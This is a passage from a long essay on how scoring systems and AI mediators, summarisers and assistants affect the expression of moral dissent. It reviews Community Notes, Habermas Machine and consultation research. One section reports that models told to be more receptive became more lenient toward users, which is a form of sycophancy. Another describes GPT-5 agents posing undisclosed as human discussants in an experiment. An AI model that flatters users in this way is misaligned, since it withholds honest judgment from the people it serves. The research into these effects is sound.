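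Notes on controversial subjects also did relatively worse. Before the cutoff, about 6% of posts that received a first note got one that ended up "Helpful", whether or not the subject was controversial. Afterwards the share was 12.6% for controversial subjects and 19.9% for others. Both rose partly because Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness around then.

The most important result for dissent comes from 1,052 people who were active before the rule. The share of the minority's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's, but the minority's total number of ratings did not fall. This shift toward safer subjects fits the idea that people avoid notes on which they cannot earn points.

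Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted the notes by subject only roughly. They counted the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial, and their main classifier could not assign a subject to 64% of notes. They also sorted the notes with two language models, which agreed with the classifier on the subject of only about 11% of the notes they shared. But the gap between controversial and other notes appeared with all three methods, and when the researchers defined controversy by how much each note divided raters.

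### Other possible causes

Comparing contributors before and after the October 1, 2022 cutoff is difficult because Twitter was changing in other ways. Musk bought the company 26 days later, and it was showing notes to more people and admitting more contributors. The minority could have shrunk because different people joined, so Alimohammadi and colleagues compared early users, who were active before October 1, with new users, who joined in the following three months. The table shows how many in each group were on the minority side during and after the transition to the new rule, as calculated with two versions of Twitter's code.

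| Share on the minority side | Early users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 code | 31.4% → 24.8% | 50.3% → 49.5% |
| 2025 code | 30.8% → 27.8% | 48.8% → 49.6% |

Early users moved toward the majority and new users hardly moved, so it is unlikely that new users alone caused the shift. New users were split about evenly, so by themselves they should have enlarged the minority. With the newer code, however, the early users' shift is less than half as large.

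The comparison cannot show that early users changed how they voted. The model places people relative to everyone else, so when thousands of newcomers rate the same notes, an early user's position can move even if that person has stopped rating. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of Musk's purchase, which may have affected people who volunteered under the old management differently from those who joined under the new.

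The timing raises a more serious problem. Only new contributors had to earn the right to write notes until December 21, 2022. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes a notice from that day in which the company extended the rule "retroactively" to all contributors. Alimohammadi and colleagues measured the shift from the start of October to the start of January, so the early users, who were the group that shifted, were exempt for all but about the last eleven days. Early users may have cared about their new scores anyway, and new users may have conformed from their first day, which would leave no shift to observe. But these possibilities make the contrast between the groups much weaker evidence that the rule caused the shift.

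The drop in controversial notes has other possible explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues found that notes about cryptocurrency and scams became common from 2023. Nearly everyone dislikes scams, so these notes would raise the success rate of uncontroversial subjects under any scoring rule. Raters also tend not to rate notes about hard-to-check claims, even though contributors write them as often as notes about easy ones, according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026). Laziness would not explain why behavior changed in a particular month, but a rule that rewards quick, safe ratings could make it worse.

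A better test would be to randomly excuse some new contributors from scoring and compare their ratings with everyone else's. Even without that, researchers could ask contributors to rate a few notes again in private, with nothing at stake. If the private ratings were more divided than the public ones, people were hiding their opinions.

### Less partisan but more negative

Raters had already become less divided before the rule existed. Until the end of February 2022, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be positive. The program then switched to bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) used 8,805 notes to compare the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it.

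They built a network for each period, in which a link between two contributors is positive if one mostly rated the other's notes as helpful and negative if not. Then they looked for the division into two camps that came closest to having only positive links within each camp and only negative links between them. Their alignment score is 1 if the fit is perfect and 0 if it is no better than when the positive and negative links are shuffled at random. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649 between the two periods, while the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. When they kept only people present in both periods, alignment fell further, to 0.620, and negative links rose to 44.6%.

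Conflict therefore continued, but it was less often between opposing camps. That could help people learn, because in the models Zollman surveys, people discount objections from those they distrust, and a contributor may find it harder to dismiss a "Not Helpful" from someone who usually agrees with them. But the rating comes with little more than a reason picked from a list, such as "opinion or speculation", so the contributor may not learn much from it.

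Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings rose because contributors need Rating Impact and can spot a flaw in a note more easily than they can check its sources. But the company introduced Rating Impact in September 2022, the last month of their data, so it can't explain much of the increase. Their study is also observational, and the number of raters roughly doubled between the periods they compared.

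Both studies describe contributors moving toward the middle, which Bertani and colleagues interpret as people learning to look past their own side and Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret as people learning to hide disagreement. The ratings would look the same in either case. The studies may also be describing the same movement, since the gradual decline in division that Bertani and colleagues found from March 2022 on could have continued past October. Alimohammadi and colleagues found a sudden extra drop at their cutoff, but they estimated it from nine weeks on either side, and Musk took over Twitter during the fourth week after it, which could have contributed to the drop.

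Opposing raters also turn more negative once X displays a note, whereas simple deference to a visible consensus would make them more positive. Ratings made after a note has its status usually no longer affect a contributor's score, so some of these raters may have held back their disagreement until it would probably not affect their scores. Chuai and colleagues think partisan or coordinated voting is the more likely explanation, but their data can't separate the two.

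People with strong opinions still take part in the program despite the scoring. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings and that the most active are considerably more polarized than the rest. Because points accumulate, disagreeing with an outcome is much riskier for a newcomer with four points than for a contributor with hundreds. Any pressure to conform probably falls hardest on occasional participants, who may include people trying out an unpopular view for the first time.

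### Rewarding consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose scoring people by how predictable they are, given their views. The software first fits the usual model and calculates its prediction error for each rating. It then averages each person's squared errors and fits the model again, giving each person a weight of 1 divided by that average.

Suppose Ana votes against the majority every time, and the model has learned this. It predicts that she will rate three notes 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and she rates them 0, 1 and 0. Her average squared error is 0.01, so her weight is 100. Ben has no clear pattern. The model predicts 0.6 each time, and he gives 1, 0 and 1. His average squared error is about 0.23, so his weight is about 4.4. Ana's ratings count nearly 23 times as much as Ben's, although she disagrees with most people. Under the present rule, she would lose her vote if too many of her ratings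 went against the outcome.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings better than the current one. The average error was 5.7% lower and the median error 28% lower, which suggests that it improves typical predictions much more than it reduces large errors. But predicting ratings well is different from choosing good notes. The proof that the method recovers a note's true helpfulness also assumes that raters report their honest opinions, which is in doubt. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how people would behave if a platform adopted the method.

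People would probably adapt to this rule too. A loyal partisan who always votes for one side is easy to predict and would gain weight, while someone who judges each note on its merits might lose it. The method also protects only disagreement that the model can represent. The woman may rate every note about farm animals on the same principle, but if her opinion of crates has nothing to do with left and right, a model with only a left-right line will treat her consistency as error and give her vote less weight.

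This scoring could also penalize people for learning. If her brother came to agree with her about crates, he would start rating notes differently from how the model predicted, and his vote would count for less until the model adjusted to his new ratings.

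## AI mediators that write consensus statements

Ranking and scoring affect who sees a claim without changing its wording. An AI mediator replaces several people's opinions with a new text meant to represent the whole group. A dissenter's claim may reach everyone who reads that text or nobody, depending on what the software writes and how it chooses between drafts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

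Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Tessler and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered three questions in roughly an hour, without talking to each other.

For each question, members spent five minutes privately writing their opinions and reasons. The first of the machine's two language models turned these into 16 candidate statements, and the second, smaller one predicted how each member would rank them. The software used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and kept the winning statement. It repeated this several times, and the members then ranked the winners themselves to choose an initial group statement.

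The members then criticized that statement in private, and the same procedure, with their critiques as added input, produced a revised version. Finally, each member said which version they preferred.

The first model was trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. The second was trained on earlier participants' rankings, with the same kind of formula developers use to fit an assistant's reward model.

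Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest win. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model writes ten versions of one idea.

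### A dissenter in a group of five

Suppose the woman who objects to pig crates uses the machine with her brother, her aunt and two cousins, the younger of whom has private doubts. The question is whether it is wrong to buy pork from pigs kept in crates, and there are three candidate statements:

- A: Crates are acceptable, and people who buy the pork do nothing wrong.
- B: Pigs should have more room, and shops should say how farms keep them.
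- C: Keeping pigs in crates is wrong, and everyone who buys the pork shares the blame.

The table gives each person's agreement with each statement, from 1 to 7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Brother | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Aunt | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Older cousin | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Younger cousin | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A beats B by three votes to two and C by four to one, so the Schulze method picks A. The method uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it doesn't take into account that A's three supporters would be fairly happy with B, while the woman rejects A completely.

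Bakker et al., who built the machine's predecessor, combined predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. One of their rules, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the statement whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is 1 for A and C and 4 for B, so B wins. B also wins under the rule they used for their main results, which picks the statement with the highest average score.

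The choice of counting rule can therefore decide between A and B, but C always loses, because a rule that protects the least satisfied person also protects the brother from his sister's accusation. Under the Rawlsian rule, she avoids a statement she rejects but gets one that doesn't mention blame. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since all three statements would tie if she scored B as 1. It assumes that her 4 means the same as her brother's, which Bakker et al. accept for simplicity.

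In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements, which voters find interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the voters prefer the insulting statement, it wins. They propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core, a concept from voting theory that gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. In a group of five, one person can block a statement if they prefer more than 80% of the candidates to it.

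With 16 candidate statements, the woman could block the three she likes least. With only three candidates she could block none, since the two she prefers to A are 67% of the total. Her four relatives could block C if they all preferred the same four of the 16 statements to it. This veto, too, can keep out the statements a lone dissenter finds worst, but it doesn't get her own claim into the result.

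Her relatives might never read C, because it would probably lose the simulated election. The software doesn't show members each other's opinions, so her relatives would learn about her accusation only if one of the winning statements included it.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length (about 126 words against 105). The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and neither side's statements went through a critique round. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative,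 but no better at including the minority view.

Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate sample, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediator, and their groups stayed as divided as before. Groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediation procedure may matter more than the AI.

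The most important result for dissent is that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. Tessler and colleagues used software to turn each text into a list of numbers, treated the numbers as coordinates, and drew a line from "I disagree" to "I agree" for each question. If the majority's opinions lie at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, a group statement at 0.64 gives the minority a weight of 0.36. On average, minorities made up 29% of a divided group. The initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29, equal to their share, and the revised statements gave them 0.36.

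This is good evidence against the simple charge that the machine suppresses dissent, because a system that ignored the minority's critiques would not have moved its statements toward them. Members also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones about two thirds of the time.

The measure has two weaknesses, though. A statement can move away from the majority's end of the line either because it includes the minority's objection or because it states the majority's view more vaguely. The measure also defines the minority by their side of the question. If the question had been whether pigs should have more room, all five relatives might have said yes, and the woman's claim about blame would not have counted as a minority view.

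In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, so a minority position can become the majority one during this process. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They also note that the participants were all in the UK, and that people who meet only through software miss the nonverbal cues and relationships that come with talking in person. They recommend using the machine only within a larger process whose organizers choose participants carefully.

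### Left out, watered down or persuaded

Suppose the family's final statement is B: pigs should have more room, and shops should say how farms keep them. It doesn't include the woman's claim that buyers share the blame, and this could have happened in three ways.

The software may have left her claim out because nobody else supported it. Or it may have turned "everyone who buys the pork shares the blame" into a vaguer request for labels, which at least implies that shoppers have choices to make. Or she may have changed her mind. If a critique from her brother led to a revised statement that included the fact that shops don't say where their pork comes from, she might decide that people who can't know about the crates are not to blame. In that case, leaving out her original claim makes the statement accurate.

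The difference between these cases matters greatly for moral learning, but a reader of B cannot tell them apart. High endorsement doesn't distinguish them either, since she might endorse B because it persuaded her, because it is a fair compromise, or because she is tired of the subject.

People who used the machine said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. But in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. So in at least 27% of rounds, people who reported no change of view still preferred the group's words to their own. Some probably just found the statement better written. Others may have accepted a weaker version of what they believed without noticing, as can happen with a rephrasing tool.

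A system that seeks broad support for its statements may weaken their claims to get it. Konya and colleagues point out that people on different sides agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on specific ones. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system that uses AI personas to teach people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but poor. The Habermas Machine's developers have warned that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

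There is some evidence that people were persuaded, both toward the majority view and toward the minority view. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32% of the time and the minority grew 20 to 26% of the time. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people had drifted toward the majority because they read more statements that leaned that way, and found no sign of it. But some dissenters may have given way once they realized they were outnumbered, and their ratings would look the same as if they had been persuaded.

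Researchers could separate the three cases by privately asking each dissenter whether they still held their original claim, whether the group statement included it and, if they had changed their mind, what reason had convinced them. Someone who still holds a claim that the statement omits is unrepresented on that point, even if they warmly endorsed the statement.

### What critics object to

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine treats agreement as a required outcome of discussion and cannot conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable. Members take part only four times, twice to write and twice to rate, and always alone, so they never have to defend a position to one another. The machine presents its output as the result of a completed process, although in a democracy people should always be able to reopen a decision.

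The article argues that the designers misread Habermas, who thought people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Volpe. On this reading, Habermas would want the woman and her brother to listen to each other, but would not consider the dinner a failure if they still disagreed at the end.

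The criticism is partly right. Most groups in the experiments remained divided on the underlying question, so the procedure allows disagreement to continue. Tessler and colleagues add that a group statement can express a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The design allows but does not require a statement such as "four of us see nothing wrong with buying this pork, and one of us thinks we share the blame." Such a statement would have to win an election against others that read more like agreement.

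Palomo Hernández also criticizes how the designers chose the questions. A language model generated them from the designers' examples, and the designers then vetted them. The aim was to find topics that already divided people, which is a serious problem for moral dissent. A practice that nearly everyone accepts, as nearly everyone in the hotel kitchen accepted unpaid cleaning, doesn't look divisive until somebody objects to it. Palomo Hernández concedes, though, that choosing questions is not strictly part of the machine, and a group could use it to discuss its own questions.

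Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to the lack of contact between people. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes disagreements and emotional responses as "where the most meaningful democratic work occurs", because they help people understand each other's values. He criticizes Tessler and colleagues for measuring agreement but not whether members came to respect or trust one another.

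In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. This answers part of the complaint, but only through self-report. In Tessler and colleagues' comparison, people who read each other's unmediated opinions did not converge. That comparison is of limited help because those people read four short paragraphs instead of having a conversation, and no group in the experiments talked face to face.

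A language model can also facilitate a discussion instead of replacing it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity, some with a facilitator and some without. People's average rating of how heard they felt was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of the two kinds tested. Neither kind made people feel much more or less heard, at least in a task that was unlikely to make anyone angry.

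Privacy also has advantages. The younger cousin can admit doubts in a private box without upsetting the aunt, and the family may find out that the woman is not the only one with doubts. But she and the cousin still type separately, and neither learns who the other doubter is.

Sætra also worries that people will see a machine's statement as neutral and stop questioning it. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. But in the experiments, every participant was asked to criticize the statement, and their critiques changed it. The danger is greater for people who read only the final text, such as an official who receives it as the view of the public.

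Wichers's more basic objection is that optimizing for agreement removes political loss. She follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, will always conflict. Democracy therefore needs ways for people who lose a decision to keep their standing to challenge it, such as opposition rights and judicial review, but people who lose out under an algorithm have no such standing.

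Opponents of the gag rule kept losing in the House, but the recorded votes showed that their numbers were growing. A family that publishes statement B with everyone's endorsement has no such record, so next year nobody will be able to see whether the woman has gained a supporter. The record is missing mostly because organizers don't publish the rankings. The software has them, and organizers could release them with the statement.

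Wichers contrasts the AI mediator with a chatbot run by the Japanese party Team Mirai, which took more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions from voters before the 2026 election. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, and other parties promised to cut the consumption tax. The chatbot's records helped Team Mirai notice a significant minority who doubted the cut was wise, and the party chose to represent them. It won 11 seats and almost 7% of the vote. AI helped a dissenting view reach the public because the party wanted to know who disagreed and didn't need everyone to accept a single text.

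### Summaries of thousands of opinions

A lone dissenter in a group of five is a fifth of the group and can criticize the draft, but a lone dissenter among a thousand people whose opinions are summarized has neither advantage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing large sets of opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, then had 4,500 other people write their own opinions and rate summaries. They used these ratings to train a model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

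An evaluation of 18 models also tested how well they represent minorities, using 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The writers said whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented the people who said it did less well than it represented the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores on the main test.

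The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. The models represented most of these less well too, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers instead picked the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the results.

There was little overlap between the people who thought their opinions were unusual and the people whose opinions were unusual. Many who thought they were unusual had said much the same as others. One of them wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed. Other people had unusual opinions and didn't know it, such as the person who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race.

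The gaps are hard to interpret as suppression. A short summary mostly describes common themes, so it will resemble common opinions more closely, and the study did not test summaries written by people. If a summary gave the woman's accusation one accurate sentence and spent the rest on welfare standards, it might still score low for her. The scores are also approximate, since the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. But the finding was consistent across models, so an organizer is unlikely to solve the problem by switching models.

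These results don't contradict those for the Habermas Machine. Its initial statements gave minorities weight proportional to their numbers, and only the statements revised after participants' critiques gave them more. Most summaries of public comments have no critique round. If that round is what gave minorities the extra weight, an organizer who drops it to save time when scaling up to thousands of people will lose the feature that helped dissenters most.

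### Evidence from public consultations

Governments already use language models to read what the public sends them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. California used similar tools to consult residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Without such software, a city government might have to read only a sample of the responses, which could also leave out dissent.

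Weinberg warns that summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise concerns about a particular immigrant neighborhood, and the software files them under "community impact". That vaguer label still covers the comments, but an official would not learn from it what the commenters objected to. The error is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often it happens in real consultations.

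An AI tool can misread dissenting comments and still score high on accuracy. *When Models Disagree* (2026) uses 1,260 real comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about what food shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the federal food aid program. The final rule must be based on an official record that includes such comments, so misreading even one matters. If 25 of the comments were unusual and a tool misread all of them but got the rest right, it would still be 98% accurate. The researchers propose running several models and examining the comments they interpret differently. This should catch some misread dissent, but not a comment that all the models misread in the same way.

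The European Commission received 4,325 responses between July and October 2025 to a consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, which concerns matters such as manipulative website design. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes software that extracts claims from these responses and links each one to the paragraph it came from. If the woman's accusation appeared in a report as "concern about animal welfare", a reader could follow the link and read what she wrote. A claim that the software never extracted is harder to find, because someone has to start from the responses and look for what is missing from the report.

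Officials can also disregard the public without AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of government consultations about AI, describes how Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government said that citizens' comments had improved the plan, but the final document kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes made in response to comments. A summary that left out a fifth of the dissenting comments would be an improvement on a process like this one, which left out nearly all of them.

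Weinberg therefore proposes that independent testers check whether a tool preserves dissenting and uncommon contributions about as well as human summarizers do, and that governments not use tools that fail. An agency could run a simple version of this test itself before using the software. Staff could pick out 100 dissenting comments by hand and write down what each one objected to and whom it blamed. They could then give the full set of comments to the software and, separately, to a team of people, and count how many of the 100 objections each summary left out and how many it made vaguer.

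## Designs that keep dissent visible

An agency can measure how much dissent it is losing by counting the objections that a summary leaves out, but counting doesn't restore them. Researchers have proposed ways to preserve objections by changing how assistants disagree with users, how groups discuss issues, and how software combines many opinions. A few of these designs have been tested on a large scale, while others have hardly been tested.

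### Disagreeing without giving way

If an assistant agrees with the woman's brother about pig crates, he loses a critic, but if it bluntly tells him he is wrong, he may stop listening. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* describes an alternative, receptive independence, in which a model shows that it understands the user's view but keeps its own judgment. For example, if a user likes a poem that the model thinks is poor, the model can acknowledge the poem's appeal and then point out its flaws.

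Telling a model to be more receptive can make it more lenient toward the user. The researchers gave models the same personal conflicts in two forms, once in the user's own voice and once as a story about somebody else, and compared how much the models blamed that person in each. A score of 0.5 means the framing makes no difference, and a higher score means the model goes easier on the user. With an instruction to respond more receptively, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

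Separating the judgment from the wording worked better. Each model first wrote its answer, then used a tool that rewrote it more receptively while keeping the verdict. Claude became more receptive by 1.4 standard deviations and Gemini by 2.1, measured against human-written comments, and their scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50.

The team also showed 200 people replies, some written by humans and some by models, that told someone they were in the wrong, next to more receptive versions of the same replies. Participants rated the receptive versions of the human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. The difference for model replies was only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive. Participants also expected people to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, but the team did not observe whether anyone did.

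Rewriting can also lose the reasons for a verdict. In a larger set of rewritten comments, 97.9% kept their verdict, but the check did not cover the reasons. A reply could still tell the brother that he shares the blame, yet describe the crates so mildly that he can't see why. He also has to raise the moral question himself, because if he only asks for a roast pork recipe, a receptive model can give him one without mentioning pigs' lives.

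### Assistants that challenge on purpose

Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilder, argues in an article for the Kroc Institute that developers should build assistants that bring out competing values instead of reducing a conflict to one safe answer. She notes that Anthropic, in its 2026 constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, asks the model to challenge users when needed.

An AI system can challenge people by asking them questions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system asked people to explain their own position and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no less in control than people in the other conditions. People also tend to see an AI that disagrees with them as biased and one that agrees as unbiased, even when both are equally slanted. Questions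 may avoid this problem with counterarguments.

An opinion can become less extreme without becoming better supported. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* points out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, got tired or deferred to the machine. If making opinions less extreme counted as success, so would talking an abolitionist into mild disapproval of slavery.

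The same researchers built CONSIDER, a prototype for practicing disagreements in which people's identities are at stake and no principled middle ground exists. It works in five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a prepared list, with entries such as abortion, immigration and war, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. A model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
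3. A second model reads the summary and writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent will not give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. A third model argues with the user from that profile.
5. Other models analyze the transcript, marking where the two sides agreed and how far the user admitted uncertainty.

CONSIDER's designers fix the opponent's profile before the argument starts so that the opponent can't drift toward the user's view. That should help against sycophancy, but nobody has yet tested whether it does. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, and the designers identified several risks from the discussion. Users might come to prefer the software to arguing with people, adopt its summary as their own belief, or treat the exchange as a debate to win. The prototype also can't look anything up, so it may miss a false claim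 about farming.

CONSIDER's prepared list, like the questions in the Habermas Machine experiments, favors disputes that people already recognize, so the woman could rehearse her argument about crates only if somebody added the topic.

### Staged and sincere dissent

The opponent in CONSIDER holds none of the views it argues for, and evidence suggests this matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case. Participants read arguments that supposedly came from other group members but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but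 people who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the number and quality of solutions from groups with a sincere dissenter and groups with one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate's real opinion matched the role, some knew that it differed, and some didn't know the advocate's opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three.

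Psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She also thinks a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one person who challenges it frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, tested an AI agent assigned to dissent. They had 217 university students discuss in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups were made up entirely of people, while in others the third member was a GPT-5 agent that either supported the other two or questioned their ideas. The researchers did not tell the students about the agents, and only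 about a quarter of those who had one noticed.

The supportive agent improved the discussion more. In its groups, people backed or qualified 86% of their claims, compared with 77% in groups with the contrarian and 76% in groups without AI. About a fifth of all participants changed their decision. Jin and colleagues estimated the chance of a change at 30% with the contrarian, 21% with the supportive agent and 17% without AI, but these differences were not statistically significant.

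Jin and colleagues think the contrarian modestly broadened the range of values that people mentioned. Their word counts are weak evidence for this, because the clearest difference was that groups with the contrarian used more words about care and harm, which were already the most common moral words in every group.

Most of the students believed the contrarian was a person, so knowing it was staged can't explain why they ignored it. Perhaps an agent that questions whatever others propose gives them less to answer than a person who holds a position and defends it. The discussions also lasted only ten minutes and involved no accusations.

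If people learned that AI agents had been posing as human dissenters in their discussions, they could dismiss the next real dissenter as a bot. A safer use of AI would be to find sincere dissenters. When a family discusses pig crates, for example, software could show them what a named worker in a pig shed wrote, with a link to the original, and anyone who doubted the account could look the worker up.

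### Showing agreement and recording disagreement

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish software that finds agreement among statements people have written from software that writes the agreement itself. The first kind keeps people's own words and can also correct false impressions of what others think. They cite an experiment in which people who saw the actual distribution of opinions reached more agreement across party lines and became more willing to act together.

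But at the dinner, such a picture might show that the woman is alone, which could make her quieter. Software that only finds agreement also can't help a claim that nobody else has considered yet. It should therefore probably show people the reasons behind minority answers along with the numbers.

Another option is to publish a minority report with the group's statement, as courts have long done with dissenting opinions. In 1896, the US Supreme Court upheld segregated railway cars, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The Court rejected segregated schools 58 years later. Harlan's dissent didn't bring that about by itself, but in the meantime anyone who looked up the ruling could read the case against it in the same volume.

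An AI mediator could do something similar with little extra work. After the final round, each member would answer a private question about whether the statement leaves out anything they still believe. The software would print the answers below the statement, with the number of people who share each one. Dissenters should write this text or at least approve it, since a model that drafts the minority report can soften it just as it can soften the statement.

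In a family of five, everyone will guess who wrote a minority report, and some members may refuse a fair compromise to get a paragraph of their own. A consultation with thousands of participants also needs a rule for which objections to print. The case for minority reports in AI mediation rests mostly on the example of the courts. Researchers could easily test it by giving some officials a consultation's statement alone and others the statement with its minority report, then asking both groups a week later what the public had disagreed about.

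### Five statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes software that writes a short list of statements, called a slate, instead of looking for one statement that everybody can accept. It shares out the places on the slate in proportion to support. With n people and k statements, any group of at least n/k people who agree closely enough has a claim to a place.

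Suppose 100 people give their opinions on pig crates, and 20 of them share the woman's view that everyone who buys the pork shares the blame. The slate has five statements, so 20 people are just enough to get one. People rate from 0 to 6 how well a statement captures their view, and a language model predicts their ratings for statements they haven't seen. The software scores each possible statement by the lowest rating among the 20 people who rate it highest.

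If the 20 dissenters would all give the blame statement a 6, and no other group of 20 would rate any statement above 5, the blame statement goes first on the slate. The software then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the other 80. Their four statements might be about farmers' incomes, the price of food, stricter welfare rules and personal choice. A reader of the slate sees the woman's accusation unsoftened, although 80% of the group rejects it.

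If only 15 people agreed with her, the 20 people who rated the statement highest would include five who rated it 0, so its score would be 0. The 15 would probably end up with the statement on welfare rules. With a longer slate, a statement needs fewer supporters. In the example about school meals, 25 of 400 people agreed with the woman, so she would need a slate of at least 16 statements.

The formal guarantee is a little weaker than the example suggests. The software matches every person with one statement, in groups of equal size. If 20 people would all rate the same statement at 6, at least one of them must get a statement that they rate 6 or higher. This rule prevents the software from ignoring a group altogether, but it doesn't guarantee that every member gets a statement they rate that highly. Fish and colleagues also require each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because they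 argue that the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive statements if people could collect partial agreement from several.

They prove the guarantee for a model that predicts ratings perfectly. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it put pairs of different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. They then collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and had the software write five statements. Another 100 residents rated the statements. Of these, 84 said the one matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

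That is a strong result, but most Americans have heard the main positions on this subject many times, and a model may predict people's reactions to an unfamiliar moral claim less well. The software also condenses each person's answers into bullet points before it writes anything, which could soften an accusation.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to assistants that simulate people with different views while they answer a user. Whether the woman's view appears would then depend on whether the simulated people include anyone like her.

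### Choosing whose judgment decides

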